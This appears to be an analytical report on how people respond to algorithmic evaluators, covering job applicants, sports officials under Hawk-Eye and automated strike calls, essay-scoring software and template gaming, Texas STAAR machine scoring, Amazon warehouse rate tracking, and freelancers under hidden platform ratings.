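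An employer who trusts human graders therefore has no clear evidence that captions got worse. Without adjustment, the decline appears only in the grades from ChatGPT, the evaluator these people were supposed to please, so if they were trying to game it, they didn't succeed.

Almog and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people writing for a human may have kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer concise writing. If so, this was another mistaken lay belief, since the graduate students rewarded length even more than ChatGPT did. The second is motivation. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, people with a human grader averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Someone who cares less about a machine's approval may take less trouble, whatever they believe it reads. That would also fit the lower effort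 that Goergen and colleagues' participants claimed when facing an AI.

### Deciding whether to apply

An evaluator can also affect who does the work. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, advertised a real web developer job in the United States. They invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five written interview questions, and randomly assigned each person to be told that either AI software or a hiring team would evaluate the answers.

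With the hiring team assessing applicants, 51.6 percent of the women and 60.4 percent of the men completed the application. With the AI assessing them, the women's rate rose by about 18 percentage points and the men's fell by about 13, making women much more likely than men to finish. Only about a quarter of the 726 people were women, so the size of their response is uncertain, but the study measured actual behaviour in applying for a real job rather than self-ratings. The researchers found no sign that the AI attracted better or worse qualified applicants.

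The researchers' explanation is that women expected fairer treatment from software. In a separate survey of 129 people in the American tech workforce, women expected more bias against themselves from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected about the same from both. The survey makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, because the respondents were different people from the applicants.

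People's beliefs about whether the evaluator is fair can affect who applies, even if they have no idea which qualities it rewards and nobody writes their answers differently. A company that compared applications from before and after it adopted AI screening could easily mistake a change in who applied for a change in how people write.

### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye

Sport offers unusually good records of how people behave under review, because cameras can establish the right answer independently of the official's call. Since 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments have been able to challenge a line call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If the system contradicts the official, a screen in the stadium shows the mistake and the call changes.

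*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from after. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both sets, so the researchers could check the officials' original calls against the same standard. Before challenges were allowed, officials wrongly called "in" on about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line. Once players could challenge, that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The second change is too imprecise to be conclusive on its own, but the contrast between balls just outside and just inside the line is statistically significant.

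The rules give officials a reason to lean towards "in". If Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is settled because the ball was out. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Fear of correction alone would not explain the shift very well, because officials moved towards the mistake that was more likely to be corrected. Among mistakes within 100 millimetres of the line, reviews corrected 34 percent of the wrong "in" calls and 22 percent of the wrong "out" calls.

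The officials' overall accuracy did not clearly change under review. Within 100 millimetres of the line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. On serves landing within 20 millimetres, though, their error rate rose by 7.3 points from about 32 percent. Whether the new mix of errors is worse depends on how much harm each kind does. By the researchers' calculations, if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the damage of a wrong "out" call, ignoring the officials' response makes review look more valuable than it is.

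Officials also reacted to particular corrections. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they leaned 11.5 percentage points more towards "in" on later close balls in the same match than after it upheld one. This makes it less likely that the overall shift came only from differences between the tournaments in the two periods. That remains a concern, because the main contrast shrinks from 14.5 to 10.2 points and is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only tournaments observed both with and without review.

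The study can't show that officials were responding to a machine in particular, as Almog and colleagues acknowledge. Officials' calls were not publicly reviewed at all until Hawk-Eye was introduced. Human reviewers watching slow-motion replays, with the same power to reverse calls in front of a crowd, might have produced the same shift.

### Baseball umpires and a new strike zone

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed the strike zone, an area over home plate, and a ball if it didn't. In 2026 Major League Baseball began letting players challenge these calls by appealing to an automated system. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls made between 2015 and August 2026.

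The study measured where an umpire's boundary between balls and strikes lies and how abruptly the calls change across it. The boundary gets sharper if the umpire becomes better at telling pitches apart, but moves without getting sharper if the umpire merely adopts the machine's standard. In 2026 the boundary moved further towards the machine's zone than expected from the trend of earlier seasons, while its sharpness stayed close to its existing trend.

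Most of the reduction in errors came from umpires calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone. For four-seam fastballs near the edge of the zone, they called strikes on 25.0 percent of pitches outside it, down from an average of 41.9 percent in earlier seasons. They called balls on about 15 percent of those inside it, the same as before. For changeups, a slower pitch, that share rose from 13.3 to 18.1 percent.

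These errors are measured against the machine's definition of the strike zone, which is also new. *Inside Baseball* (2026) explains that the league spent seven years refining the system and that the zone it tested differed from the one in the rulebook. Because the league introduced the new definition and the challenges in the same season, Lee and colleagues can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. The sports site FanSided also reported that umpires were already calling fewer borderline strikes in 2025, perhaps because they were preparing for the system or because something else had changed.

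Umpire Scorecards, a site that grades umpires, explains in *Automated Balls and Strikes* that it now uses the machine's zone because a system that can overturn calls effectively defines a strike. The machine's zone was a proxy for the strike zone and is now its definition, so moving towards it counts as accuracy. A sports league can do this because a strike is whatever its rules say it is, but an employer can't make a caller feel understood by defining empathy as a high score.

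In earlier seasons, umpires generally called a smaller strike zone for batters with more selections to the All-Star Game, the annual match between the league's best players. That advantage narrowed in 2026, which looks like a real improvement however the league defines the zone. The evidence for a similar change for pitchers is weaker, and umpires still called a larger zone when the count favoured the batter, as they had for years.

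After the system changed a single call from a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger strike zone for the rest of the game, mostly at the edge where they had made the mistake. Lee and colleagues could not detect this adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect.

The officials provide firmer evidence for the second premise than the applicants do. They could see which calls the system reversed and what followed, and their recorded decisions changed. Job applicants can usually only guess how they will be evaluated, and there is still little evidence that this guess changes their work as well as how they describe themselves. The captioning experiment doesn't provide that evidence because everyone in it knew the criteria. A better test would give applicants the same problems without the criteria, tell some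 to expect an AI assessor and others a human one, and have the solutions graded by judges who didn't know which assessor each applicant expected.

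## Partial coverage: what essay-scoring software reads and how test takers respond

Testing companies have scored essays by computer for decades and have published much about how their programs work. One of the best documented programs is e-rater, owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE for graduate school applicants and the TOEFL for learners of English. It is a clear example of an evaluator that measures only part of what makes an essay good. Proof that somebody can fool the program does not show that test takers write differently because of it.

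### From essay to score

Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, described a version of the program that used ten features.

| Features | What the program measures | What this roughly stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style (4) | Errors and stylistic faults, relative to the essay's length | Command of the language |
| Organisation (1) | How many parts of a standard five-paragraph essay are present | Structure |
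| Development (1) | The average length of those parts | How fully the writer works out ideas |
| Vocabulary, word length (2) | How rare and how long the words are | Choice of words |
| Topic vocabulary (2) | How closely the words match those in essays that people graded from 1 to 6 | Relevance and content |

To measure organisation, the program labels stretches of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. The score drops if the conclusion is missing or if there are fewer than three main points with support, but a fourth main point adds nothing. A student with one good argument could therefore raise this score by splitting it into three, whether or not the essay got better. But the parts would be shorter, which lowers the development score unless the student also writes more.

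The program converts each feature into z, the number of standard deviations by which the essay is above or below average. The score is

a + b × (w1·z1 + w2·z2 + … + w10·z10)

where the weights w add up to 1, and a and b give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. Organisation and development generally had the largest weights. Organisation alone made up 22 percent of the total for the TOEFL and 33 percent for American seventh graders. The two topic features together averaged 15 percent.

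Suppose the weights are 45 percent for structure (organisation and development), 25 percent for errors, and 15 percent each for word choice and topic vocabulary, with a = 3.5 and b = 2. A short essay that makes one sound argument might be one standard deviation below average on structure, one above on topic vocabulary and average on the rest. It would score 3.5 + 2 × (−0.45 + 0.15) = 2.9. A long, ornate essay that drifts away from the question might be one standard deviation above average on structure and word choice, one below on topic vocabulary and average on errors. It would score 3.5 + 2 × (0.45 + 0.15 − 0.15) = 4.4.

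A human rater could decide that an essay that misses the question deserves no more than a 2, however fluent it is. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that GRE raters seemed to apply conditional rules like this. E-rater instead computes a weighted sum of features, so strength on one can always make up for weakness on another.

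None of the ten features measures whether a reason supports its conclusion or whether an example is true. The program measures these qualities only indirectly, because people who reason well also tend to stay on topic and finish their paragraphs. Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, acknowledged this. He called the quality of interest a "trin" and its measurable stand-in a "prox", the same distinction as between construct and proxy.

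Scores based on partial coverage can still be useful. Attali and Burstein compared two essays each from almost 2,000 school students and found that e-rater's scores for the two correlated at 0.59, about the same as the 0.58 for the average of two human raters. But they also warned against relying on agreement with human raters. A program that counted only words would agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, yet it would clearly not be a valid test of writing. Length predicts quality in a timed test because good writers tend to write more, but it would stop doing so if weak writers learned to write more too.

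### Fooling the program

ETS tested its own essay-scoring program, e-rater, early on. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 people, among them students, linguistics professors and ETS writing specialists, and told them how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for. They asked these writers to produce some GRE essays that e-rater would score higher than they deserved and others that it would score lower. Two trained raters, who did not know what each writer intended, graded all 63 essays for comparison.

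Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 did. Six of these beat the human score by only half a point, but three beat it by three points or more on a scale from 1 to 6. Of the 24 essays meant to score too low, only 10 did. The most successful trick was repeating the same paragraphs several times, sometimes with small changes. Other writers scored too high with faulty logic or rambling in complex sentences full of relevant words. By the time Powers and colleagues summarised the study in 2014, ETS had added flags that sent essays with this kind of repetition straight to human raters.

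Les Perelman, a former director of the writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided a better-known demonstration. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical-looking nonsense, including the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life". In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reported submitting 19 pairs of these essays to an ETS practice website for the GRE. The lowest-scoring pair received 4 out of 6 for each essay, and the highest received 6 for each.

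Sixteen of the 38 essays got a 6, and 14 of those had between 950 and 999 words. This fits a program that rewards length, but we would need the lengths of the other 22 essays to tell how much length contributed. Perelman also says that Mark Shermis, an advocate of automated scoring, ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs, which gave it only 2s and 3s.

ETS responded by building a detector for BABEL essays. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays and found that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version, which also measured coherence, gave many of them lower scores, but these were still far higher than the essays deserved. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from genuine ones, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 test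 essays.

The classifier used the features that e-rater already computed. BABEL's vocabulary is so rare that its rarity values did not overlap with those of genuine essays. Rarer words raised the score in e-rater's weighted sum, but the classifier could learn that words this rare are a sign of nonsense.

When Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on 434,656 real essays from high-stakes tests, it flagged fewer than 100. Human raters had marked nearly all of these as unscorable or given them a 1. Cahill and colleagues argue that students are unlikely to produce BABEL-like text in an exam, even from memory. Perelman agrees that no student could use BABEL there, and calls the detector a solution to a problem that does not exist. He is concerned that students can pad their essays and memorise long, rare words, and that the detector would almost certainly miss both tactics.

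Some evidence suggests that mild versions of these tricks achieve little. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80 and 90 percent of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. A student who padded heavily might gain more, but neither this experiment nor BABEL shows how many students try.

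### Memorised text in real essays

TOEFL Resources, a tutor's blog, describes a practical technique in which candidates memorise sentences too general to be off-topic and put them in both body paragraphs. This ensures that 15 or 20 percent of the essay is in perfect English, and candidates write the rest themselves. ETS researchers call such generic wording "shell" text. According to an ETS report that the blog quotes, human raters found it prevalent in GRE essays from China.

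Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found that e-rater and human raters gave most groups almost the same average scores. But on the GRE task that asks for an opinion on an issue, test takers from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. The researchers suggest that coaching schools there teach students to memorise large chunks of correct, generic prose. Human raters may mark such prose down for being somewhat off-topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure.

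Another possible cause, according to Perelman, is that the software misses many errors with "a" and "the". Mandarin has no articles, so its speakers often make such errors. But Bridgeman and colleagues found no similar gap in Taiwan, where people also speak Mandarin, so coaching is the better explanation. The gap was also smaller on the task that asks candidates to criticise a particular argument, where generic sentences are harder to use.

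People memorise text for important essay tests whoever grades them, and e-rater was worse than human raters at marking it down. The gap therefore doesn't show that these students were writing for the machine. ETS researchers found the same kind of gap in essays from September 2006 to September 2007. Those candidates were writing for two human raters, because ETS only began using e-rater to score the GRE in 2008. Perelman also cites a 1983 account of a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

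Shell text may not have helped them much either. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a program to detect it, ran the program on more than 200,000 GRE essays and had some of them regraded. They found no evidence that shell language had affected the scores, though they did find that the original scores had generally been too lenient.

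ETS had limited the damage by using e-rater only as a check. In the procedure that Bridgeman and colleagues support, a human rater grades the essay first. If e-rater's score differs too much from the first rater's, a second person grades the essay, and the reported score comes only from people. A candidate who fools e-rater but not the first rater therefore only gets a second human reader.

By 2020, according to an ETS web page that Perelman quotes, ETS was averaging the human and machine scores whenever they closely agreed. If a half-point difference counts as close, an essay with a 3 from a person and a 3.5 from e-rater gains a quarter of a point before rounding. Under the older procedure, it would have gained nothing. The incentive to write for the machine therefore depends on how the testing company uses the machine's score, as well as on what the machine can read.

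Partial coverage can also lower the scores of test takers who aren't trying to game the software. On the argument task, African American test takers averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. Perelman thinks this may be because e-rater detects non-standard verb forms well but misses many of the errors that other groups make.

### Templates and the Pearson Test of English

Pearson, whose English test can affect where people study, work or live, provides stronger evidence that test takers respond to software. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how candidates use templates and how Pearson tries to detect them.

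The simplest way to cheat on an essay test is to memorise a whole high-scoring essay, but this is impractical when the test draws on a large pool of questions. A candidate can instead memorise a template, which is an essay with gaps to fill in to suit the question. Forums, influencers and test preparation companies publish templates that they say will guarantee a high score.

One template that the researchers found online has more than 200 words and four gaps. It begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that" and then the first gap. Whatever the topic, it later includes the phrases "numerous other benefits in various fields" and "responsibility, dedication and perseverance". A candidate who put three words in each gap would write only a dozen words of the essay. The rest of the template contains the linking phrases, varied sentences and advanced vocabulary that a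 scoring program checks for. This is a clear case of gaming, because the score is meant to measure the candidate's English and someone else wrote most of the essay.

Pearson's detector works from a list of known templates. Because candidates mix parts of different templates, the researchers cut each template into smaller pieces. The program moves along the response a few words at a time and marks any stretch that nearly matches one of these pieces or the wording of the question, so changing a few words doesn't hide the match. It then counts the remaining words, which are presumably the candidate's own. A classifier uses these counts to decide whether the response relies heavily on templates. The researchers avoided training a model directly on the essays because it would tend to learn only the templates in its training examples. With a list, staff can add a new template without retraining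 anything.

To build and test the detector, Pearson's experts labelled 319 responses as having little or no templating, some, or a lot. The researchers kept 106 of them for the final test, including 55 that the experts had put in the highest category. The detector flagged 32 of those 55 and none of the other 51. Its precision (the share of flags that were correct) was therefore 100 percent, and its recall (the share of heavily templated responses it caught) was 58.2 percent.

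Pearson assembled these responses to develop the detector, so they can't be used to estimate how many candidates use templates. The perfect precision is also based on only 32 flags. Even if about 9 percent of flags were wrong in general, 32 correct flags in a row would occur about one time in 20. On the training responses, precision was 95.1 percent, although all four responses counted as false alarms contained some templated language.

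Recall is low partly because Pearson sets the detector to flag a response only when its confidence is fairly high, since a false alarm could unfairly penalise an honest candidate. Some of the missed responses contained less templated text than those the detector caught. Others used templates that weren't on the list, which gives candidates an obvious way to avoid detection.

People have trouble recognising templates too. In a separate exercise, paired readings of 4,000 responses agreed only 77 percent of the time on whether a response contained any templating. A rater who sees a template for the first time tends to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and becomes suspicious only after seeing nearly the same words in other essays. Software has an advantage because it can compare each essay with many others. ETS has taken a similar approach. In *AutoESD*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2024)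 propose a system that combines automated comparison with human review to find essays copied from prepared texts. ETS says that screening must now also catch essays written by AI.

### What candidates did when the detector changed

After Pearson released the first detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. The researchers doubted that candidates had given up templates, so they looked at recent responses and social media. They found that candidates had moved to new templates, and that influencers and forum users were discussing how the "algorithm had changed".

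Pearson added the new templates to its list and developed ways to find others automatically. Detections jumped after each later release, then declined again as the advice changed. An updated detector would have found little if candidates had stopped using templates, so the jumps suggest that they were still using them. The declines suggest that candidates then abandoned the templates it could recognise. Pearson did not run a controlled experiment, and the test or its candidates may have changed in other ways over those months. But coincidence is unlikely because the pattern repeated after each release.

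We can't tell how large the response was, because Pearson removed the percentages and dates from its published graph. Even a sharp fall in template use could involve only a small share of candidates if few used templates to begin with.

The Pearson case supports the second premise, that people know or guess what the evaluator reads, better than the studies of job applicants do. Pearson's candidates can take the test several times, compare scores and follow coaches who make a living from noticing what works, so no single candidate needs to understand the software. If a template stops earning high scores, the news spreads and the coaches recommend another.

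Switching to a new template is close to evasion because it keeps the software from recognising memorised text. But unlike evasion, it may also keep a human rater who hasn't seen the template from recognising the text as memorised.

More encouragingly, the researchers also noticed that online videos increasingly warned that a template alone would not earn a high score. Samant and colleagues point out that the videos were in effect advising candidates to answer the question in correct English, since they told them to write about the question, put more than single words in the gaps and make sure their additions were free of errors.

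Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom model helps to explain why. In it, students study when cheating takes more effort for the same marks. If a detector keeps making old templates worthless, relying on templates takes more effort because candidates must find and memorise new ones. At some point, even candidates who are no more honest than before may find it easier to write more of the essay themselves.

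Pearson's evidence for this shift is weaker than its evidence for the switch to new templates. The researchers give no count of the videos, and they work for or with a company that has an interest in showing that its detector improves behaviour. Candidates who follow the advice to fill the gaps with longer phrases are also still using the template. To find out whether candidates' English improved, Pearson could interview a sample of them before and after a release, on topics they couldn't prepare for.

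It is also unclear whether templates made the parts of the work that the software does not read any worse. A candidate with weak English might have written a poor essay without one, so the main harm may be that the score tells a university or employer less about the candidate. Showing that templates lowered the quality of the unread parts would require evidence that candidates spent time memorising that they would otherwise have spent learning English. That is plausible, but Pearson did not measure it.

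### Texas and the zeros

School superintendents in Texas have blamed scoring software for poor results on STAAR, the state's standardised test. The Texas Education Agency began using an automated engine to score most written answers in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the test by then had six to seven times as many written questions as before, and that people needed a great deal of time to score them. The superintendents said the engine gave too many zeros, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*. The agency blamed a new scoring rubric.

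Many of the zeros came before the scoring engine. KERA News' *Almost half of Texas fourth graders scored a zero on the STAAR* reports that 46 percent of fourth graders got a zero on their essays in spring 2023, the first spring of the redesigned test, when people still graded them. Before the redesign, the figure for students across the state was about 5 percent. The new test had different questions and a stricter rubric, and nearly all students had to type their answers. The engine may have added zeros later, but it can't have caused the original jump.

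Some essays get a zero under fixed rules, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The engine gives a zero to any essay that has eight words or fewer or is mostly copied from the reading passage or the question. In spring 2024, 9.6 percent of third graders' essays were too short and 5.4 percent were mostly copied. The rubric also requires a zero for spelling and grammar whenever the ideas earn a zero, even if the essay is written correctly.

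The Texas engine covers more than the ten features Attali and Burstein described. Its developers train models for each question on human-scored answers, using features related to meaning as well as to grammar, spelling and paragraphing. The engine alone scored about 72 percent of the 9.7 million written answers that spring. People also scored the rest, and their scores replaced the engine's. The answers people scored included a random sample, answers with unusual wording and answers the engine had scored with low confidence.

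Critics often cite the results when districts ask for a human to regrade essays. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35 percent came back with higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Statewide, scores had changed by then on about 28 percent of some 21,600 resubmitted reading tests. That was roughly 6,200 tests out of more than 3 million.

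These figures don't measure the engine's error rate. Districts choose which tests to send, and they pay $50 for each one whose score stays the same, so they have good reason to pick those that look too low. The state also never lowers a score on review. Suppose two equally good graders disagree on 60 percent of the submitted essays, and each gives the higher score in half of those cases. Under this rule, 30 percent of the scores would rise and none would fall. The court that rejected the districts' lawsuit in July 2025 similarly said that rescoring can reveal a disagreement without showing which score was right.

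The results for third graders are harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Of roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, 85 percent came back with higher scores, and nearly 40 percent of the students gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. The selection of tests may still explain part of this, but gaps that large warrant an investigation using a random sample of third-grade essays. Rescoring also raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts, but an agency spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that the engine had graded none of the answers involved.

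Even a complete record of scoring errors would not show whether schools now teach writing differently. In the same Houston Public Media story that KERA News carried, Jodi Pilgrim, an education professor and former fourth-grade teacher, predicts that teachers will develop a writing formula, especially now that machines do the scoring. If they do, machine scoring would not be the only reason. The redesign also introduced essays in every tested grade from the third up and gave students passages to write about. The state uses test results to rate schools from A to F, so teachers might well have turned to a formula with human graders too.

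People still score every written answer on the Spanish-language version of the Texas test, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), so classes preparing for that version can serve as a comparison group. If teachers are adapting to the engine, lessons and practice essays should have become more formulaic since December 2023 in classes preparing for the English version than in those preparing for the Spanish one. An equal change in both groups would more likely come from the new test.

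A few teachers address machine scoring in their lessons. Sarah Walker, who teaches tenth-grade English in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she makes sure students know a machine will grade their STAAR essays. She thinks she once had AI score a practice essay so they could see feedback from the kind of system that would grade them. But she also had them write a long research paper by hand until the final step so they wouldn't use AI to write it, and she says she would rather get an unpolished essay than one AI produced.

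## Recorded activity: how algorithmic management changes jobs

Employees often have much less room to adapt their work to software than candidates in an essay test, who choose every word they write. A warehouse worker doesn't choose which orders come in, and the employer may have arranged the whole job so that software can follow it. Researchers call it algorithmic management when software does part of a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, tracking pace or scoring performance. Algorithmic management is a hard test for the third premise, that people have something at stake and room to adjust.

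### Capture

*Surveillance and capture* (Agre, 1994) defines capture as arranging work so that a computer can follow it, and contrasts it with surveillance, which people usually picture as Big Brother watching. A camera above a warehouse aisle is surveillance, because it films people collecting items however they happen to do it. With capture, the employer reorganises the collecting itself so that a computer can track it as it happens.

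In *Changing Places*, Agre (2001) set out five stages of capture, using a library's lending system as the main example. The stages also fit the work of Amazon warehouse pickers, who collect ordered items from the shelves, as *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes it.

1. Analysis: an analyst reduces the work to things and actions that a database can hold. In picking, the things are workers, shelf locations, items and the containers called totes. The action is scanning one of them.
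2. Articulation: the analyst writes a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted sequence of actions. A shift is a badge scan followed by any number of picks. A pick is a tote scan, a location scan and an item scan, in that order.
3. Imposition: the employer gets people to follow the grammar. A screen shows the picker what to scan next.
4. Instrumentation: the employer installs equipment that registers each action. Amazon puts barcodes on nearly every object in the building, including workers' badges, and gives workers scanners.
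5. Elaboration: the employer finds further uses for the records. The time between scans becomes an hourly rate, and managers discipline people whose rate is too low.

Work that the system has no category for appears in the scan record only as time. If a picker straightens a shelf or shows a new colleague where to go, the system registers a longer gap between two scans, so the record can look the same as if the picker had been working slowly.

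According to Agre, the more structure a system imposes, the more an organisation can do with the records, but the more of their time people spend supplying them. For example, software that requires engineers to record detailed reasons for each design decision can slow down their design work.

Designers can avoid reorganising an activity by having software guess from rough signals. Agre discusses a public display that treated a passer-by's glance as interest in the topic on the screen. Its developers found that people wanted clearer prompts about which movements would control it, because they had noticed that their glances had effects and wanted to use them as commands. Speech software in call centres can likewise begin by scoring ordinary conversation, but an agent who learns that apologies affect the score has a reason to start using phrases that the software can count.

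### Room to adjust in an Amazon warehouse

Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers over two years and interviewed 16 workers, each from a different warehouse. Workers in these communities described a standard of more than 200 items an hour for new pickers, or about one every 18 seconds, and 420 in peak season, or about one every 9 seconds.

Workers who miss the target risk discipline or dismissal. One told Cheon and Erickson that managers treated 99.6 percent of the target as underperformance unless they accepted the worker's excuse. The same worker said that a 15-minute break counts against the rate. A picker with a target of 200 items an hour who takes one such break in a ten-hour shift must collect 2,000 items in nine and three-quarter hours, or about 205 an hour. The system also logs "time off task" after a few minutes without a scan, and another worker said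 that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

There is little room to adjust in such a job, but workers found some. They call their methods "tricks".

| Trick | Effect on the record | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Print the barcodes for several locations and items, then scan them all in one spot | Very fast picking | Less walking, but no location scan at the shelf |
| Scan one book and its shelf ten times, then shelve ten copies together | Very fast shelving | Fewer movements, but a miscount makes the inventory wrong |
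| Log out for five minutes so that the system gives a spread-out route to someone else | A higher rate for one picker | Another picker does the walking |
| Ask the worker at the next station to scan an item for you | No time off task | A longer break |

A scan is used as evidence of a physical event, such as a particular item leaving a particular shelf. Printed barcodes let a worker produce the scan without going to the shelf. Whether this is gaming depends on what the trip achieved. The worker who described the trick said that pickers otherwise keep going back and forth because the computer tells them to. She has improved the job if those trips served no purpose, but if pickers used them to notice missing or misplaced items, she has raised her rate by skipping a check. Amazon could find out by comparing inventory errors after printed and ordinary scans. It has reason to do so, since one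 interviewee said the company regards mismatches between recorded and actual stock as its biggest issue.

Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to stamp out these tricks because most of them serve management's interest in high productivity. They draw on the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who worked in a factory where people made a game of beating their quotas, which relieved their boredom and gave the company more output. The comparison fits some tricks better than others. Burawoy's colleagues beat their quotas partly by speeding up their machines, which produced more parts, whereas a picker who gets out of a bad route raises their own rate without increasing the number of orders shipped.

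Managers affect how much leeway workers have. When the system wrongly recorded one worker as being on break for an hour, managers accepted the worker's explanation. The worker credited a decent relationship with them. Others may get a warning for the same error. Managers also have their own scores. A worker described managers hiding hours in the system to protect their throughput figure, which is total volume divided by total hours. If a team handled 10,000 items in 100 hours, hiding 10 of those hours would raise the figure from 100 to about 111 items per hour.

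These interviews show how the tricks work, but not how common they are or how much they inflate the figures. Cheon recruited the sixteen interviewees from communities where workers trade tips, and many others declined to talk, often because of their nondisclosure agreements with Amazon or because they had no energy left. Amazon could measure how much printing location barcodes inflates pick rates by disabling it in some warehouses. If recorded pick rates fell there while orders shipped per hour of labour stayed the same, the fall would be roughly the amount of inflation. If shipments per hour fell too, the trick had actually saved time.

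### Work that leaves no record

Scanners in Amazon's warehouses closely track receiving, shelving, picking and packing goods. Workers call the rest "indirect" labour, which includes restocking workstations, clearing away empty totes and training new staff. One trainer enters a labour code by hand because the computer would otherwise show someone doing nothing. Another worker at first assumed that the computer tracked everything. After she moved from picking to carrying totes, she noticed that managers had stopped scanning her badge, and one told her that they entered her work manually.

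According to the argument about unmeasured quality, such work will suffer, but Amazon's division of labour gives it some protection. Someone who clears totes for a whole shift has no pick rate, so working carefully can't lower it. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended separating jobs in this way.

Unrecorded effort within a recorded job is more exposed. The trainer complained that Amazon's rate gives workers no extra credit for large, awkward items or for problem items that nobody can fully process. One worker responds by first picking a large quantity of chocolate bars, which raises her rate and leaves her some slack for heavy things like popcorn machines later. She still picks the popcorn machines, so this may do no harm, but if everyone put them off, the orders that contained them could ship late. Cheon and Erickson did not have the shipping records that would show whether this happened.

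Office jobs often mix recorded and unrecorded work within the same hour. Suppose an analyst spends three hours of an eight-hour day reading a printed contract and discussing it with a colleague. Software that counts keyboard and mouse activity would show at most five hours of work. She could read less carefully, or she could keep the mouse moving, as people at Teleperformance's Greek offices reportedly did. A code for "reading", like the trainer's code, would remove the reason to do either. But someone would have to enter the code, which is the extra work Agre warned about, and a manager would have to trust it.

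Call-centre agents whose scores affect their pay have a strong incentive to adjust what they say, and some freedom to do so. The British studies of these agents rely on surveys and interviews, so they are better evidence of the pressure on agents than of its effect on calls. Because call centres record their calls, an employer could measure that effect. It could take calls from before and after the scores began to affect pay, and ask listeners who didn't know the dates to judge how well each agent had helped the caller. If the software's scores rose and the listeners' did not, the agents had probably learned to game the software.

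### Freelancers and a hidden rating formula

Freelancers who find work online have far more freedom than pickers because they can choose projects, clients and contract lengths. In *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) studied how they react when an algorithm rates them by criteria they can't see. The study draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and observation as a registered user of a large platform, where freelancers do skilled work such as software engineering, design and data analysis.

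The platform had a practical reason to hide the criteria. Rahman explained in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021) that freelancers had found the earlier rating system easy to game, and that nearly all of them had close to five stars. Such similar ratings did little to help clients choose. Under the new algorithm, some freelancers' scores fell at the end of a project even though they could see nothing that had gone wrong, while others' scores rose or stayed the same. Even the most successful freelancers could not work out why, and they had no way to appeal.

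Some freelancers experimented with different types of projects and contract lengths to see what would raise their score. Others tried to preserve their score by avoiding new clients or by working for the platform's clients outside the platform. Rahman found both responses among people with high and low scores. Which response a freelancer chose depended on how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had already dropped.

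Freelancers who depended on the platform and whose scores had fallen tried to persuade clients to deal with them outside it, although the platform could suspend their accounts for doing so. Those who did not depend on it looked for other ways to find gig work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

High stakes therefore led some freelancers to give the algorithm less work to score, instead of doing more of what it scored. Taking a client off the platform is close to evasion, because the client still sees all of the work but the rating algorithm scores none of it. The platform also loses its revenue from the job. This doesn't suggest that the work itself got worse, but future clients have less information about the freelancer.

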